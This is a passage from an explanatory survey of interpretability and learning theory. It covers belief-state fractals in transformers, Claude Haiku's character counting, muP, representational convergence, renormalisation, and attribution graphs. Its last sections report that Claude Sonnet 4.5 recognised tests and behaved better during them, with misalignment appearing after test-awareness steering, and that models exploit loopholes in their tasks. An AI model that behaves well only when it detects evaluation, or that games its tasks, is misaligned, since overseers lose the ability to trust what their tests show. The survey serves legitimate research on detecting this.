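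Gupta and colleagues also moved an early-layer activation round the ring at a steady speed. The model's behaviour hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. In ordinary text, too, the activations clustered at the seven days and left the gaps empty. These results do not contradict the derivation from word statistics, which gives positions only for words that exist. That derivation does not justify assuming that every point on a smooth curve drawn through those positions means something.

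### A fractal calculated in advance

The clearest advance prediction concerns models trained on artificial sequences. A hidden Markov process emits tokens while moving between states that an observer can't see. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used one called Mess3, which has three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. At each step it has a 90 per cent chance of staying in its state and a 5 per cent chance of moving to each of the others. It then emits the token that matches the state it is now in 85 per cent of the time, and each of the other two 7.5 per cent.

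An ideal predictor that knows these rules keeps a list of probabilities for the three states, called a belief state. Write the list as η, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting token x. After seeing x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

The belief starts at one third for each state. If the first token is A, it becomes 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If the second token is also A, it becomes 0.975, 0.013 and 0.013. If the second token is B instead, it becomes 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052.

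Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. Seeing an A moves every point into a smaller, distorted triangle that extends towards the first corner, and B and C do the same for the other two. Each possible next token maps these three triangles to three smaller ones, which makes nine in total, and so on. The beliefs that sequences can produce therefore form a fractal, a pattern that repeats inside itself at ever smaller scales. Its exact shape follows from the probabilities of the process, with no reference to any neural network.

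Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token in Mess3 sequences. They hypothesised that it would have to track the belief state, and then looked for the fractal in its final layer. To find it, they fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers of the residual stream to the three probabilities:

b ≈ Wa + c

where a is the activation vector, b the ideal belief, and W and c hold the adjustable numbers. Applied to the activations, the map drew the predicted fractal.

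When researchers fit a map to a target, they may find the target even if it is not there, so the controls matter. The map has few adjustable numbers compared with the tens of thousands of possible sequences of up to ten tokens. When Shai and colleagues fitted it on 20 per cent of the data, the other 80 per cent still formed the fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

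In Mess3, the beliefs are closely tied to the next-token probabilities, so the network could be representing only those probabilities. The team therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. Some of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token but differ about later ones. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in distances between the transformer's representations, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31 per cent. But the geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers.

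The theory specifies which information a good predictor must keep, but not how the predictor must store it. Someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The fact that training produces a linear representation therefore still needs an explanation. Shai and colleagues also note that they found beliefs in the network but did not test whether it updates them by anything like Bayes' rule.

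### Later predictions from the same theory

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how the beliefs form. In a one-layer transformer, they found the expected fractal at the end and an unexpected one between the attention and the neurons. Their explanation, which came afterwards, is that Bayes' rule processes a sequence one token at a time, but an attention head handles all earlier tokens at once and can only add up their separate contributions. Adding three kinds of vector with fading weights also produces a fractal, so finding a fractal proves little unless it matches a particular shape.

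If x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, their formula multiplies attention to a token by 1 − 3x for each step back, which is 0.55 for x = 0.15. The researchers had already noticed this decay, but the formula also implies that the factor is negative when x is above one third, because a state the process has just visited is then less likely than the others. Attention weights can't be negative, so the model should need two heads, one to add and one to subtract. Models with one head did perform worse, and a second head fixed the problem. The formula for the intermediate shape fits best when the matching token appears between 20 and 60 per cent of the time, a range that excludes the original Mess3 process.

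The group has also tested predictions of more exotic shapes. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on sequences that a single quantum bit can generate but no classical process with finitely many hidden states can. The ideal beliefs for these sequences lie in a slice of the sphere that physicists use to describe a quantum bit. Trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, both represented that slice, while untrained networks fitted it badly. The networks need no quantum effects to do this, since a few real numbers are enough to describe such a belief.

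The sharpest numerical test is in *Transformers learn factored representations* by Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026). They ran five hidden processes side by side and merged the outputs into a single stream of 432 possible tokens, so the data did not show that there were five. A belief about each process takes two dimensions, so a network that tracks the processes separately needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while one that tracks every combination needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Both methods would predict perfectly, and the researchers hypothesised that the network would track the processes separately. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation, whereas tracking combinations would have required 135. Even when the researchers added noise that made separate tracking less accurate, networks first compressed to about ten dimensions and expanded only later in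 training.

### From artificial sequences to text

All these predictions depend on knowing the process that generated the data. Nobody knows that process for English, and its belief states would need far more dimensions than a residual stream has. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that language models encode their estimates about numerical sequences on curved surfaces, but leaves open whether this extends to ordinary language.

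Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity fills a triangle or a tetrahedron, as beliefs about three or four hidden states would. Thirteen groups qualified. Position inside the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature did in five of them, but in none of three randomly assembled groups. In one of the five, the corners seemed to stand for text in the third, first and second person, and pushing activations towards a corner changed the model's output more successfully than in any other group. But the second-person corner was hard to recognise even in unaltered text, and Levinson calls the results preliminary. This is a much weaker test than the fractal, because the theory led Levinson to expect such shapes somewhere in the model but did not specify which ones or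 where.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, kept the known process but made the text more realistic. Gemma 2 2B wrote ordinary documents while Jerpelea nudged its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The choice of direction followed a hidden Markov process on a ring, moving to a neighbour about every 20 tokens. A small transformer then learned from the documents alone, and a linear readout of its activations accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in the ideal beliefs. But the figure was still 41 per cent for a control model trained on text in which the direction jumped at random among the eight. Most of the readout's success therefore came from recognising the current direction, which doesn't require knowing the order of the ring.

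Jerpelea also asked whether the eight states would lie on a ring, which would connect belief states with the circle of months. In the first test they did, in perfect order. But the activations carried traces of the previous state, which was always a neighbour, and averaging over these traces is enough to produce a ring. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first change, the ring disappeared from the two main directions. A targeted search still found a plane in which the ring explained 38 per cent of the variation between states, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. An average order would explain 29 per cent, so the ring appears to be real but faint.

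### Counting characters

In a production model, observation is still ahead of theory. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published online in October 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text of fixed width. Suppose lines hold 50 characters, the current one has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". Adding a space and the word would make 51, so the model should start a new line. Its input is tokens, which don't come with their lengths, so it must compute the character count.

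A linear readout recovers the number of characters in the line almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), even though the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six dimensions hold 95 per cent of the variation in these averages. According to the theory of Karkada and colleagues, a linear readout can still work because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line.

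In this case the model uses the geometry. Erasing the six dimensions impaired the model mainly where a line break came next, and replacing the average activation for 42 characters with that for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up, slightly offset, with the curve for the line width. The match is strongest when the line is nearly full. One head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can.

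Gurnee and colleagues made some predictions. After finding one of these heads, they correctly expected to find others. They also noticed that some of the counting heads respond to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to computer code. When they inserted it into ordinary prose, the model no longer predicted the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had a moderate effect, and only a few, mostly related to code, were as disruptive as "@@". These predictions came from analyzing the mechanism, not from a theory of what training on such text should produce.

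The curve itself is only partly explained. Bending a line into several dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without making any vector very long. In a simulation, points on a six-dimensional sphere that attract their neighbours and repel all others settle into similar ripples. Chris Olah had predicted such ripples before Gorton saw them in the curve detectors of the image network InceptionV1. But nobody has derived the six dimensions, or the way the model's features for longer counts cover wider ranges, from the statistics of text. The derivation for months doesn't carry over directly, because a character count is not a word, so it has no row in the table of co-occurrences.

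In *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues extracted concepts of nuclear physics from networks trained on nuclear data. Nuclear theory existed long before these networks, but it doesn't predict which of its concepts a network will rediscover. The researchers describe the match with human knowledge as "surprisingly faithful", which suggests they had not predicted it.

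## Do findings carry over from small models to large ones?

The best-understood transformer has one layer and adds numbers modulo 113, while commercial language models have dozens of layers and billions of weights. Researchers who expect progress to come from scale object that an effect found in a small model may not appear in a large one, in which case studying the small model was a waste of time.

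Liu replies in *What's the difference* that as models grow, an effect can become more pronounced, shrink, or transform into a different effect with the same cause. The critics have shrinkage in mind, while Liu is betting on the other two outcomes. If every effect turned out to shrink, Liu would side more firmly with the critics.

In principle, researchers can easily tell expansion from shrinkage by training one architecture at several sizes and measuring how the same observable changes. But the answer can depend on which observable they choose. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, larger models needed more neurons for each token but a smaller share of their total.

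It is harder to test whether an effect in small models turns into a different effect in large ones, because anyone whose effect has vanished can claim that it did. To test the claim, researchers need a common cause that they can manipulate. Changing that cause should alter the old effect in small models and the new one in large models, and models of intermediate size should show some of both. Few results come near this standard. Liu, Liu and Gore controlled superposition in a toy model and found a similar relation between model width and the overlap of representations in real language models, but they did not manipulate superposition in those models.

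### A learning rate that transfers

Apart from scaling laws, the learning rate is the best example of a result that can be carried from small networks to large ones. Engineers can't afford to train a huge model many times to find the best learning rate, so they would like to find it on a narrower copy. This fails with the usual settings because the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider. Greg Yang and colleagues fixed this with a set of rules called the Maximal Update Parameterisation, or μP. In the experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, transformers of different widths had nearly the same best learning rate under μP.

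A learning rate that works in a narrow network can be too large for a wide one. Suppose a neuron receives n activations, each either +1 or −1. Its starting weights are random, with a typical size of 1/√n, so most of the contributions cancel and the weighted sum has a typical size of about 1 at any width. Adam, a common training rule for transformers, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single training example, those directions either all match the signs of the activations or all oppose them, so the n changes add up instead of canceling. With 100 activations and a learning rate of 0.001, one step changes the sum by about 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. With 10,000 activations, it changes the sum by about 10, which is much larger than the sum's original size. Dividing the learning rate by 100 brings the change back to about 0.1.

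μP applies this reasoning to every kind of layer. It writes the learning rate as

η = η₀ · width^c

where engineers find η₀ by tuning a small model and the theory supplies the exponent c. For the weights in the example c is −1, and other layers have other exponents. According to Simon and colleagues, every choice of exponents that keeps training from stalling or blowing up at infinite width leads to either the lazy or the rich regime. μP leads to the rich one, where networks learn features.

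Simon and colleagues compare this kind of analysis to the Reynolds number, which engineers calculate from the speed, density and viscosity of a fluid and the diameter of its pipe. Water in a pipe a tenth as wide flows in the same pattern if it moves ten times as fast. A toy network, like a scale model, is informative only if the right combination of quantities stays fixed. If a feature forms in a narrow network but not in a wide one, the wide network's settings may have pushed it towards the lazy regime. Experimenters should rule this out before concluding that the effect shrinks with size.

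The theory behind μP describes infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the rules work so well at ordinary widths. Later studies suggest that a few statistics of the network stabilize quickly as width increases and largely determine the best learning rate. μP transfers only training settings, and two networks with the same best learning rate can still learn different circuits.

### Are finite networks approximations to infinite ones?

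Many theorists believe that a practical network is a rough, noisy version of an infinitely large one. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis, after the way computers approximate continuous change in discrete steps. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and always shrinks at a rate equal to its current value reaches 0.368 after one unit of time. A computer gets 0.25 if it takes two steps, 0.349 if it takes ten, and 0.366 if it takes a hundred. In a transformer, each layer adds something to the residual stream, much as each step adds a small change to the solution. More layers would then mean finer steps, and more neurons would mean a better sample from an infinite population.

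If the hypothesis is true, large models are mainly more accurate versions of small ones, which would favour Liu's side of the argument. The 1/width law for superposition fits this, because the loss from overlapping features shrinks as the network widens, like an approximation error. But a network with unlimited width and a fixed number of features could represent them all without superposition, so a theory of the infinite network could leave out something very important for interpreting finite ones.

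Simon and colleagues accept that nobody has proved the hypothesis or even made it precise, but they say a general benefit of finite size, other than lower cost, would refute it if that benefit could not be achieved any other way. For example, a small network that generalises better because it has no room to memorise its examples would not refute the hypothesis if a large network did equally well with more weight decay. This condition is hard to meet because a defender of the hypothesis can always suggest another remedy to try.

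It is also unclear which infinite network a finite one approximates. To keep the residual stream from growing without bound as layers are added, theorists can divide each layer's contribution by the depth or by the square root of the depth. The stream changes smoothly from layer to layer in the first case and follows a random walk in the second. Transformers trained in these two ways reach qualitatively different solutions. Width raises a similar problem because an infinitely wide network can fit any fixed dataset perfectly. To explain scaling laws, theorists have to let the data grow along with the network.

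### Do capable models represent the world in the same way?

Toy models would be more useful if networks of different sizes and designs learned similar representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that they increasingly do, and propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph and its caption both reflect the same world, like shadows on the wall of Plato's cave, and better models should recover more of that world.

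Huh and colleagues measured how alike two models are mainly by comparing neighbours. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, they listed the ten pictures that a vision model placed nearest to it, and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption. The score is the average fraction of the ten pictures whose captions are on the second list. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, although they had learned from text alone. In a separate test of 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks were also more alike. One reason Huh and colleagues suggest is that the more tasks a model has to do, the fewer representations can serve them all.

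In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Some measures compare the whole arrangement of the samples, including distances. When a representation has many dimensions and there are few samples, these measures give high similarity scores even for unrelated data, and wider models get higher scores for this reason alone. Greater depth also raises scores, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two models with 40 and 24 layers have 960 pairs, any of which could match by chance.

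To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole analysis many times. The score τ that only 5 per cent of the shuffled runs exceed becomes the new zero:

calibrated score = (s − τ)/(1 − τ)

Here s is the original score and τ is the threshold, and any score below τ counts as zero. With a threshold of 0.25, an original score of 0.4 becomes 0.2. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using Wikipedia pictures and captions, as Huh and colleagues had.

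| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with language ability, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all samples | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The whole shape, after rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which samples are close together | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The representations of more capable models are more alike in which inputs are neighbours, but there is little evidence that they are more alike in the distances between inputs. Gröger and colleagues call the weaker claim, about neighbours only, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

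*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because their local measure ignored distances and their global ones depended on them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores distances, based on the shortest set of links that joins all the samples. These links became increasingly similar across models too, and the similarity weakened only when the links also had to have similar lengths. This evidence suggests that whether a measure compares relations or distances matters more than whether it is local or global.

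In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question how closely vision and language models agree. With only 1,024 pictures, two models may choose the same neighbour because the collection has no closer match. With millions, the vision model might match a car with another in the same pose, while the language model matches it with another of the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score stayed stable only when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Two vision models, or two language models, kept agreeing as the collection grew. The researchers conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

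They also found that the trend with language ability levelled off in newer models, but the captions may partly explain this. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) tested 21 language models on several collections of captions. The correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 on short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on detailed descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the captions' cleanness seems to matter more than their length. Skill at mathematics problems did not correlate significantly with agreement. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) adds that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene. This consistency changes with model size, and correcting for it alters both the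 ranking of models and the apparent trend.

Agreement between language models matters more than agreement with vision models for carrying a finding from a small language model to a large one. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, two language models of similar size shared about half of their neighbours, while the best pairs of vision and language models shared about a third. Even perfect agreement would not establish that two models compute in the same way. For example, the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition both start by placing numbers on circles, but then compute the answer differently.

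### Why training might erase its own history

Explanations of convergence usually start from the data. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) attribute it to the relations between objects and their attributes, which models represent as directions. They found that models agree more about common words than about rare ones, as expected if scarce data adds noise. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) instead look for the cause in training.

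Their starting point is that real training takes finite steps. On the loss ½w² with a learning rate of 0.1, one step multiplies w by 0.9, whereas perfectly smooth descent over the same time would multiply it by 0.905. Smooth descent reproduces the finite step almost exactly if the loss gains an extra term:

F = L + (η/4) × (average squared gradient)

where L is the original loss and η the learning rate. Ziyin and colleagues call the extra term an entropy and its pull an entropic force. In physics, such a force pulls a stretched rubber band back, because its molecules have far more ways to be coiled than straight.

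The force matters most where the ordinary loss has no preference, as between pairs of weights with the same product. In the two-weight network from the start, smooth descent conserves the difference w₁² − w₂², but a finite step multiplies it by

1 − η²q²

where q is the slope of the loss with respect to the product w₁w₂. In the first step of that example q was −8 and η was 0.05, so the factor was 0.84. Training on random batches keeps q from settling at zero. The difference therefore continues to shrink, and the network gradually loses all trace of where it started.

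Ziyin and colleagues prove a much more general result for deep linear networks. Two such networks can differ in depth and width and receive different linear transformations of the same data. At the minimum of F, with a tiny learning rate and no weight decay, every hidden layer of one network still matches every hidden layer of the other, apart from a rotation and a change of scale. In experiments, six-layer networks trained on differently scrambled images of digits came to match in this way, including nonlinear networks. Two image transformers, with 86 million and 300 million weights, matched only partly.

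The theorem doesn't fit the evidence from large models very well, though Ziyin and colleagues present it as a proof of the Platonic hypothesis. They also prove that weight decay, which is common in practice, can destroy the match. Representations that differ only by a rotation and a change of scale have the same relative distances, but large models agree least on relative distances. The theorem also applies to any network above a minimum width, so it can't explain why more capable models agree more.

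### Removing every second spin

Physicists have a well-tested explanation for why systems that differ in detail can behave alike on a large scale. It comes from renormalisation, a method for finding which details still matter in a coarser description. The simplest example is the one-dimensional Ising chain, a row of tiny magnets called spins, each with the value +1 or −1. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to

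e^(K(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + …))

where the coupling K measures how strongly neighbours prefer to agree. K is larger when the magnets interact more strongly or the temperature is lower.

To remove the second spin, we add up the contributions from its two possible values. If s₁ and s₃ agree, the total is e^(2K) + e^(−2K). If they disagree, it is 1 + 1 = 2. A direct coupling K′ between s₁ and s₃ would favour agreement by a factor of e^(2K′), so it has the same effect if

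K′ = ½ ln[(e^(2K) + e^(−2K))/2]

For K = 1, the expression in square brackets is 3.76 and its logarithm is 1.32, so K′ is about 0.66. Removing every second spin this way leaves a chain of the same kind with half as many spins and a weaker coupling. The statistics of the remaining spins stay exactly the same.

Repeating the step takes the coupling from 0.66 to 0.35, then 0.11, then 0.01. The surviving spins were originally 16 places apart and are now almost independent. A chain that started with K = 2 would need a few more steps to reach such a weak coupling. Physicists call a quantity irrelevant if it shrinks under this procedure and relevant if it grows. Materials with different atoms can behave identically at large scales because their differences are irrelevant in this sense. Such materials form a universality class.

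The method is rarely this simple. In a two-dimensional grid, removing some spins creates new couplings between distant pairs of the remaining spins. Physicists can drop those couplings to keep the description manageable, but the results are then approximate.

### Scale-aware interpretability

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want to do something similar with trained networks. They would group fine features into coarser ones and keep only those that matter for a chosen observable, such as the model's performance on a task. They are open to coarse-graining tokens, weights, activations or the data. Sparse autoencoders already offer a crude version of this grouping. One with few features may have a single feature for scientists, which one with more features may split into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer.

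What they hope to gain is a guarantee they call separation of scales. Given the coarse description, no change confined to the discarded details should be able to alter the observable X by more than a small amount ε:

|X(with the change) − X(without it)| ≤ ε

Greenspan and colleagues want a bound that covers even rarely active features, but current methods do not provide one. Tigges and colleagues could set most of a language model's neuron activations to zero with little effect on the loss, but the loss is an average over text. A feature that is active on one prompt in a million barely affects any average and could still trigger dangerous behaviour on that prompt.

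| Part of the agenda | Status |
|---|---|
| Separation of scales in physics | Proved for some idealised systems and supported by experiment in others |
| Theory of which features matter in infinitely wide networks | Exists, mostly for the lazy regime |
| Artificial datasets with a known hierarchy, for testing methods | Code available |
| A toy model of renormalisation in networks | Planned |
| A general tool for extracting features at several scales from real models | Planned |
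| A guarantee for a large language model | A long-term goal |

Greenspan and colleagues also list ways the plan could fail. Researchers might coarse-grain along the wrong scale or stop at the wrong level of detail. They might also encounter what physicists call a dangerously irrelevant quantity, which shrinks at every coarse-graining step but still changes the large-scale result. Greenspan and colleagues accept that worst-case guarantees may be unattainable for some networks.

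The hardest part may be finding something in a network that plays the role of distance. In the Ising chain, distance is the number of places between two spins. The nearest equivalent that Greenspan and colleagues describe is in image generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step. Adding noise to a picture wipes out textures first and overall shapes last, so the noise level orders details from fine to coarse. In a language model, the scale could be the length of text involved, since grammar depends on nearby words and topic on whole pages. It could also be a ranking, from strongest to weakest, of the patterns that determine which inputs the network treats as similar. These candidates need not produce the same ordering.

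A spin in the chain also interacts only with its two neighbours, and physicists rely on such locality to limit how far small disturbances can spread. In a transformer, attention can connect any two tokens within its reach, and every layer can read what all the earlier ones wrote to the residual stream. Distance would therefore have to be defined by how strongly the parts of a trained model influence one another. Greenspan and colleagues suggest looking for measures of interaction that fall off as a power law, as many do in physics.

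Greenspan and colleagues treat width as a setting that distinguishes one network from another, not as a scale. Renormalisation would connect a fine and a coarse description of the same network. To carry a finding from a small model to a large one, researchers would also have to show that both models lead to the same coarse description, meaning that they belong to one universality class. Greenspan and colleagues don't expect this to hold for networks in general.

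## Is the study of trained networks closer to biology, and which approach is more useful?

Physicists can use renormalisation because most details of a material stop mattering at large scales. Nobody has yet shown that the same is true of a language model. If many of a model's details matter, researchers may have to study trained networks the way biologists study organisms, by finding the parts and working out what each one does.

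In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeats Chris Olah's remark that AI systems "are grown more than they are built". A gardener chooses the species, water and trellis, which determines roughly where a plant will grow but not where each leaf will be. Engineers likewise choose the architecture, data and training rule, and the internal mechanisms develop during training.

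In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare training with evolution, since both follow simple principles and produce intricate mechanisms. They liken features to cells and interpretability tools to microscopes. They warn against taking the analogy too literally, because biologists can define a cell, whereas the notion of a feature is still fuzzy. The analogy does usefully lower expectations. Someone who finds out how a kidney filters blood has learned something true and important, even if no formula covers both kidneys and eyes.

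### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, to trace the steps between a prompt and the model's answer. They considered single neurons too tangled to interpret, so they trained a substitute for the neurons with 30 million features. Each feature is active on few inputs, and many are easy to describe in words.

The substitute only approximates the original, so for each prompt the researchers add error nodes, which make up the difference but have no interpretation. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed, so the method doesn't explain why an attention head attended to one token rather than another. In the resulting attribution graph, nodes are active features and arrows show which features influence which. The researchers remove the nodes and arrows that contribute little,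 then group related features by hand.

One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas. According to the graph, it does some of both. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate others that make the model more likely to name a capital. Together these lead to "Austin", and there is also a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

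The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that favour naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-naming features made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

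The researchers had fixed their labels and groups before these measurements, so the experiments could have proved them wrong. But some of the agreement is automatic, because their procedure holds activations in place up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that effects on features before that layer match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

The method also showed that the model sometimes plans rhymes in advance, which a theory of the loss would not have given anyone a reason to look for. The researchers had expected it to improvise one word at a time. But after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the next line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". They found features for planned words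 in about half the poems they examined.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The researchers' most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers. On the four tests, attribution graphs do well at predictions about individual prompts, but they offer neither a simple law nor a derivation from training, and the hand-made groups depend on the researcher's judgement.

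### Averages and exceptions

To a physicist, this can look like a step in the wrong direction. The researcher starts with a network that is too complicated to understand and adds another with 30 million features, which can combine into an astronomical number of circuits. Thermodynamics succeeded by ignoring individual molecules and finding that a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, describe a gas. Physicists who favour this approach want to find unifying principles for language models, perhaps comparable to the second law of thermodynamics. An engineer can't build an engine from that law alone, but it rules out every design for a perpetual motion machine. These physicists cite the similarity between different networks' representations as evidence that such principles exist, although that similarity is weaker than it first seemed.

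Safety failures are often narrow. If someone can get past a model's safeguards with one rhyming sentence, a quantity averaged over millions of weights will barely reflect the problem. Developers also intervene locally, for example by changing which behavior is rewarded in training or by pushing activations in a chosen direction while the model runs. A variable matters to them only if they can use it to steer the model predictably and with little effort.

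This is a good argument against relying on averages, but physicists also study phase transitions, in which a small change has a large effect. Some of their quantities can also be used to steer training. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to choose training data that sped up or prevented the formation of the induction circuit. However, they did this in small transformers, and the induction circuit works on almost any text, so a rare failure in a large model would be much harder to prevent this way.

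### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues don't think researchers have to choose between the approaches. They describe three levels at which researchers can study a model. Psychology covers the model's abilities, personality and goals, biology is mechanistic interpretability, and physics is their own learning mechanics. For example, a psychologist of models might test how often Haiku gets state capitals right, a biologist might look for the Texas step, and a physicist might ask why training produces features for states at all. They compare these levels to the neuroscientist David Marr's: what a system computes, the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that carry it out.

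They also explain that the biological approach remains mostly qualitative because functions with a human meaning are hard to express mathematically. For example, nobody can write a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs using a photograph's pixels, so people train networks to do it. Learning mechanics could still help by testing interpretability's assumptions, such as the assumptions that features are directions, that researchers can locate a circuit in particular parts of a model, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones.

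Simon and colleagues hope their theory will explain where the parts found by interpretability came from, as evolution did for the parts studied in biology. In one small example, others found a circle of months in language models, and Karkada and colleagues then derived it from word statistics. The levels don't always connect this well, as with the laws for the delay in grokking.

Liu prefers to keep "physics of AI" separate from interpretability. *What's the difference* reports two common complaints about interpretability, that it is pleasant but useless storytelling and that it is rigorous but useless mathematics. Liu complains more specifically that explanations are often too coarse to distinguish a cause from a correlation, and that the field has no agreed way to tell when an explanation is complete. Physics of AI is supposed to avoid these problems by starting with phenomenology and connecting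 the levels only gradually.

The complaint about causes applies less to recent work, as Liu partly acknowledges. The Texas swap, for example, is a clear causal test. The complaint about completeness is still fair, since Lindsey and colleagues present even their best graphs as simplifications. Liu would happily call the work interpretability if the community broadened the term.

### How much understanding is enough?

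Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also disagree about how much understanding to aim for. The ambitious camp wants a full explanation of a network, while the pragmatic camp wants interventions that solve particular problems. Researchers in either camp could favor the physics or the biology approach. Barez and colleagues list four other orientations, including studying how models learn and using models to interpret themselves.

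Neel Nanda helped work out the rotation algorithm for modular addition, perhaps the best-known success of full reverse-engineering, but he now leads a team that has stopped pursuing full reverse-engineering. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced the change. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

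The team gives several reasons. Ambitious work, both the team's and other people's, had made disappointing progress. Models had also started to behave in ways that matter for safety and that researchers could study directly, such as recognising tests or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. Most existing methods work poorly on such behaviour because it involves large models, long chains of reasoning and outside tools.

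They also list technical obstacles to a full explanation. Features can overlap across layers as well as within them. When a model samples its own words, uses tools and continues over many turns, the algorithm to explain becomes far more complicated. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts compensate, as backup heads do. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations with an error that "shows no signs of going away".

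The team also learned about measuring progress from its work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on these tools and judged them mainly by how accurately they could reconstruct activations with few active features, but it couldn't tell from this whether a better score meant more understanding. The team learned more by testing a prediction about a practical task. If the features were really more meaningful, a classifier that used only a few of them should cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. The tools remained good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but when researchers already knew what they wanted to study, building a suitable dataset worked better.

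Google DeepMind therefore asks researchers to choose a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that stands in for a goal about future models. It advises them to try simple methods first and use complicated ones only if those fail. Its main example comes from Anthropic, where tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly found a misalignment rate of 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved especially well during them.

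To measure its behaviour without that recognition, Jack Lindsey's team used a steering vector. A researcher runs a model on two contrasting prompts, takes the difference v between the activations, and subtracts a multiple of it while the model works on something else:

h′ = h − αv

where h is the original activation vector and α sets the strength. With the direction for recognising tests subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour in roughly 8 per cent of cases. A vector from a single pair of prompts worked best, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it. The researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of what was going on inside the model. The correction was only partial, though, and Google DeepMind notes how hard it is to establish that a change in behaviour comes from removing test awareness and not from a side effect.

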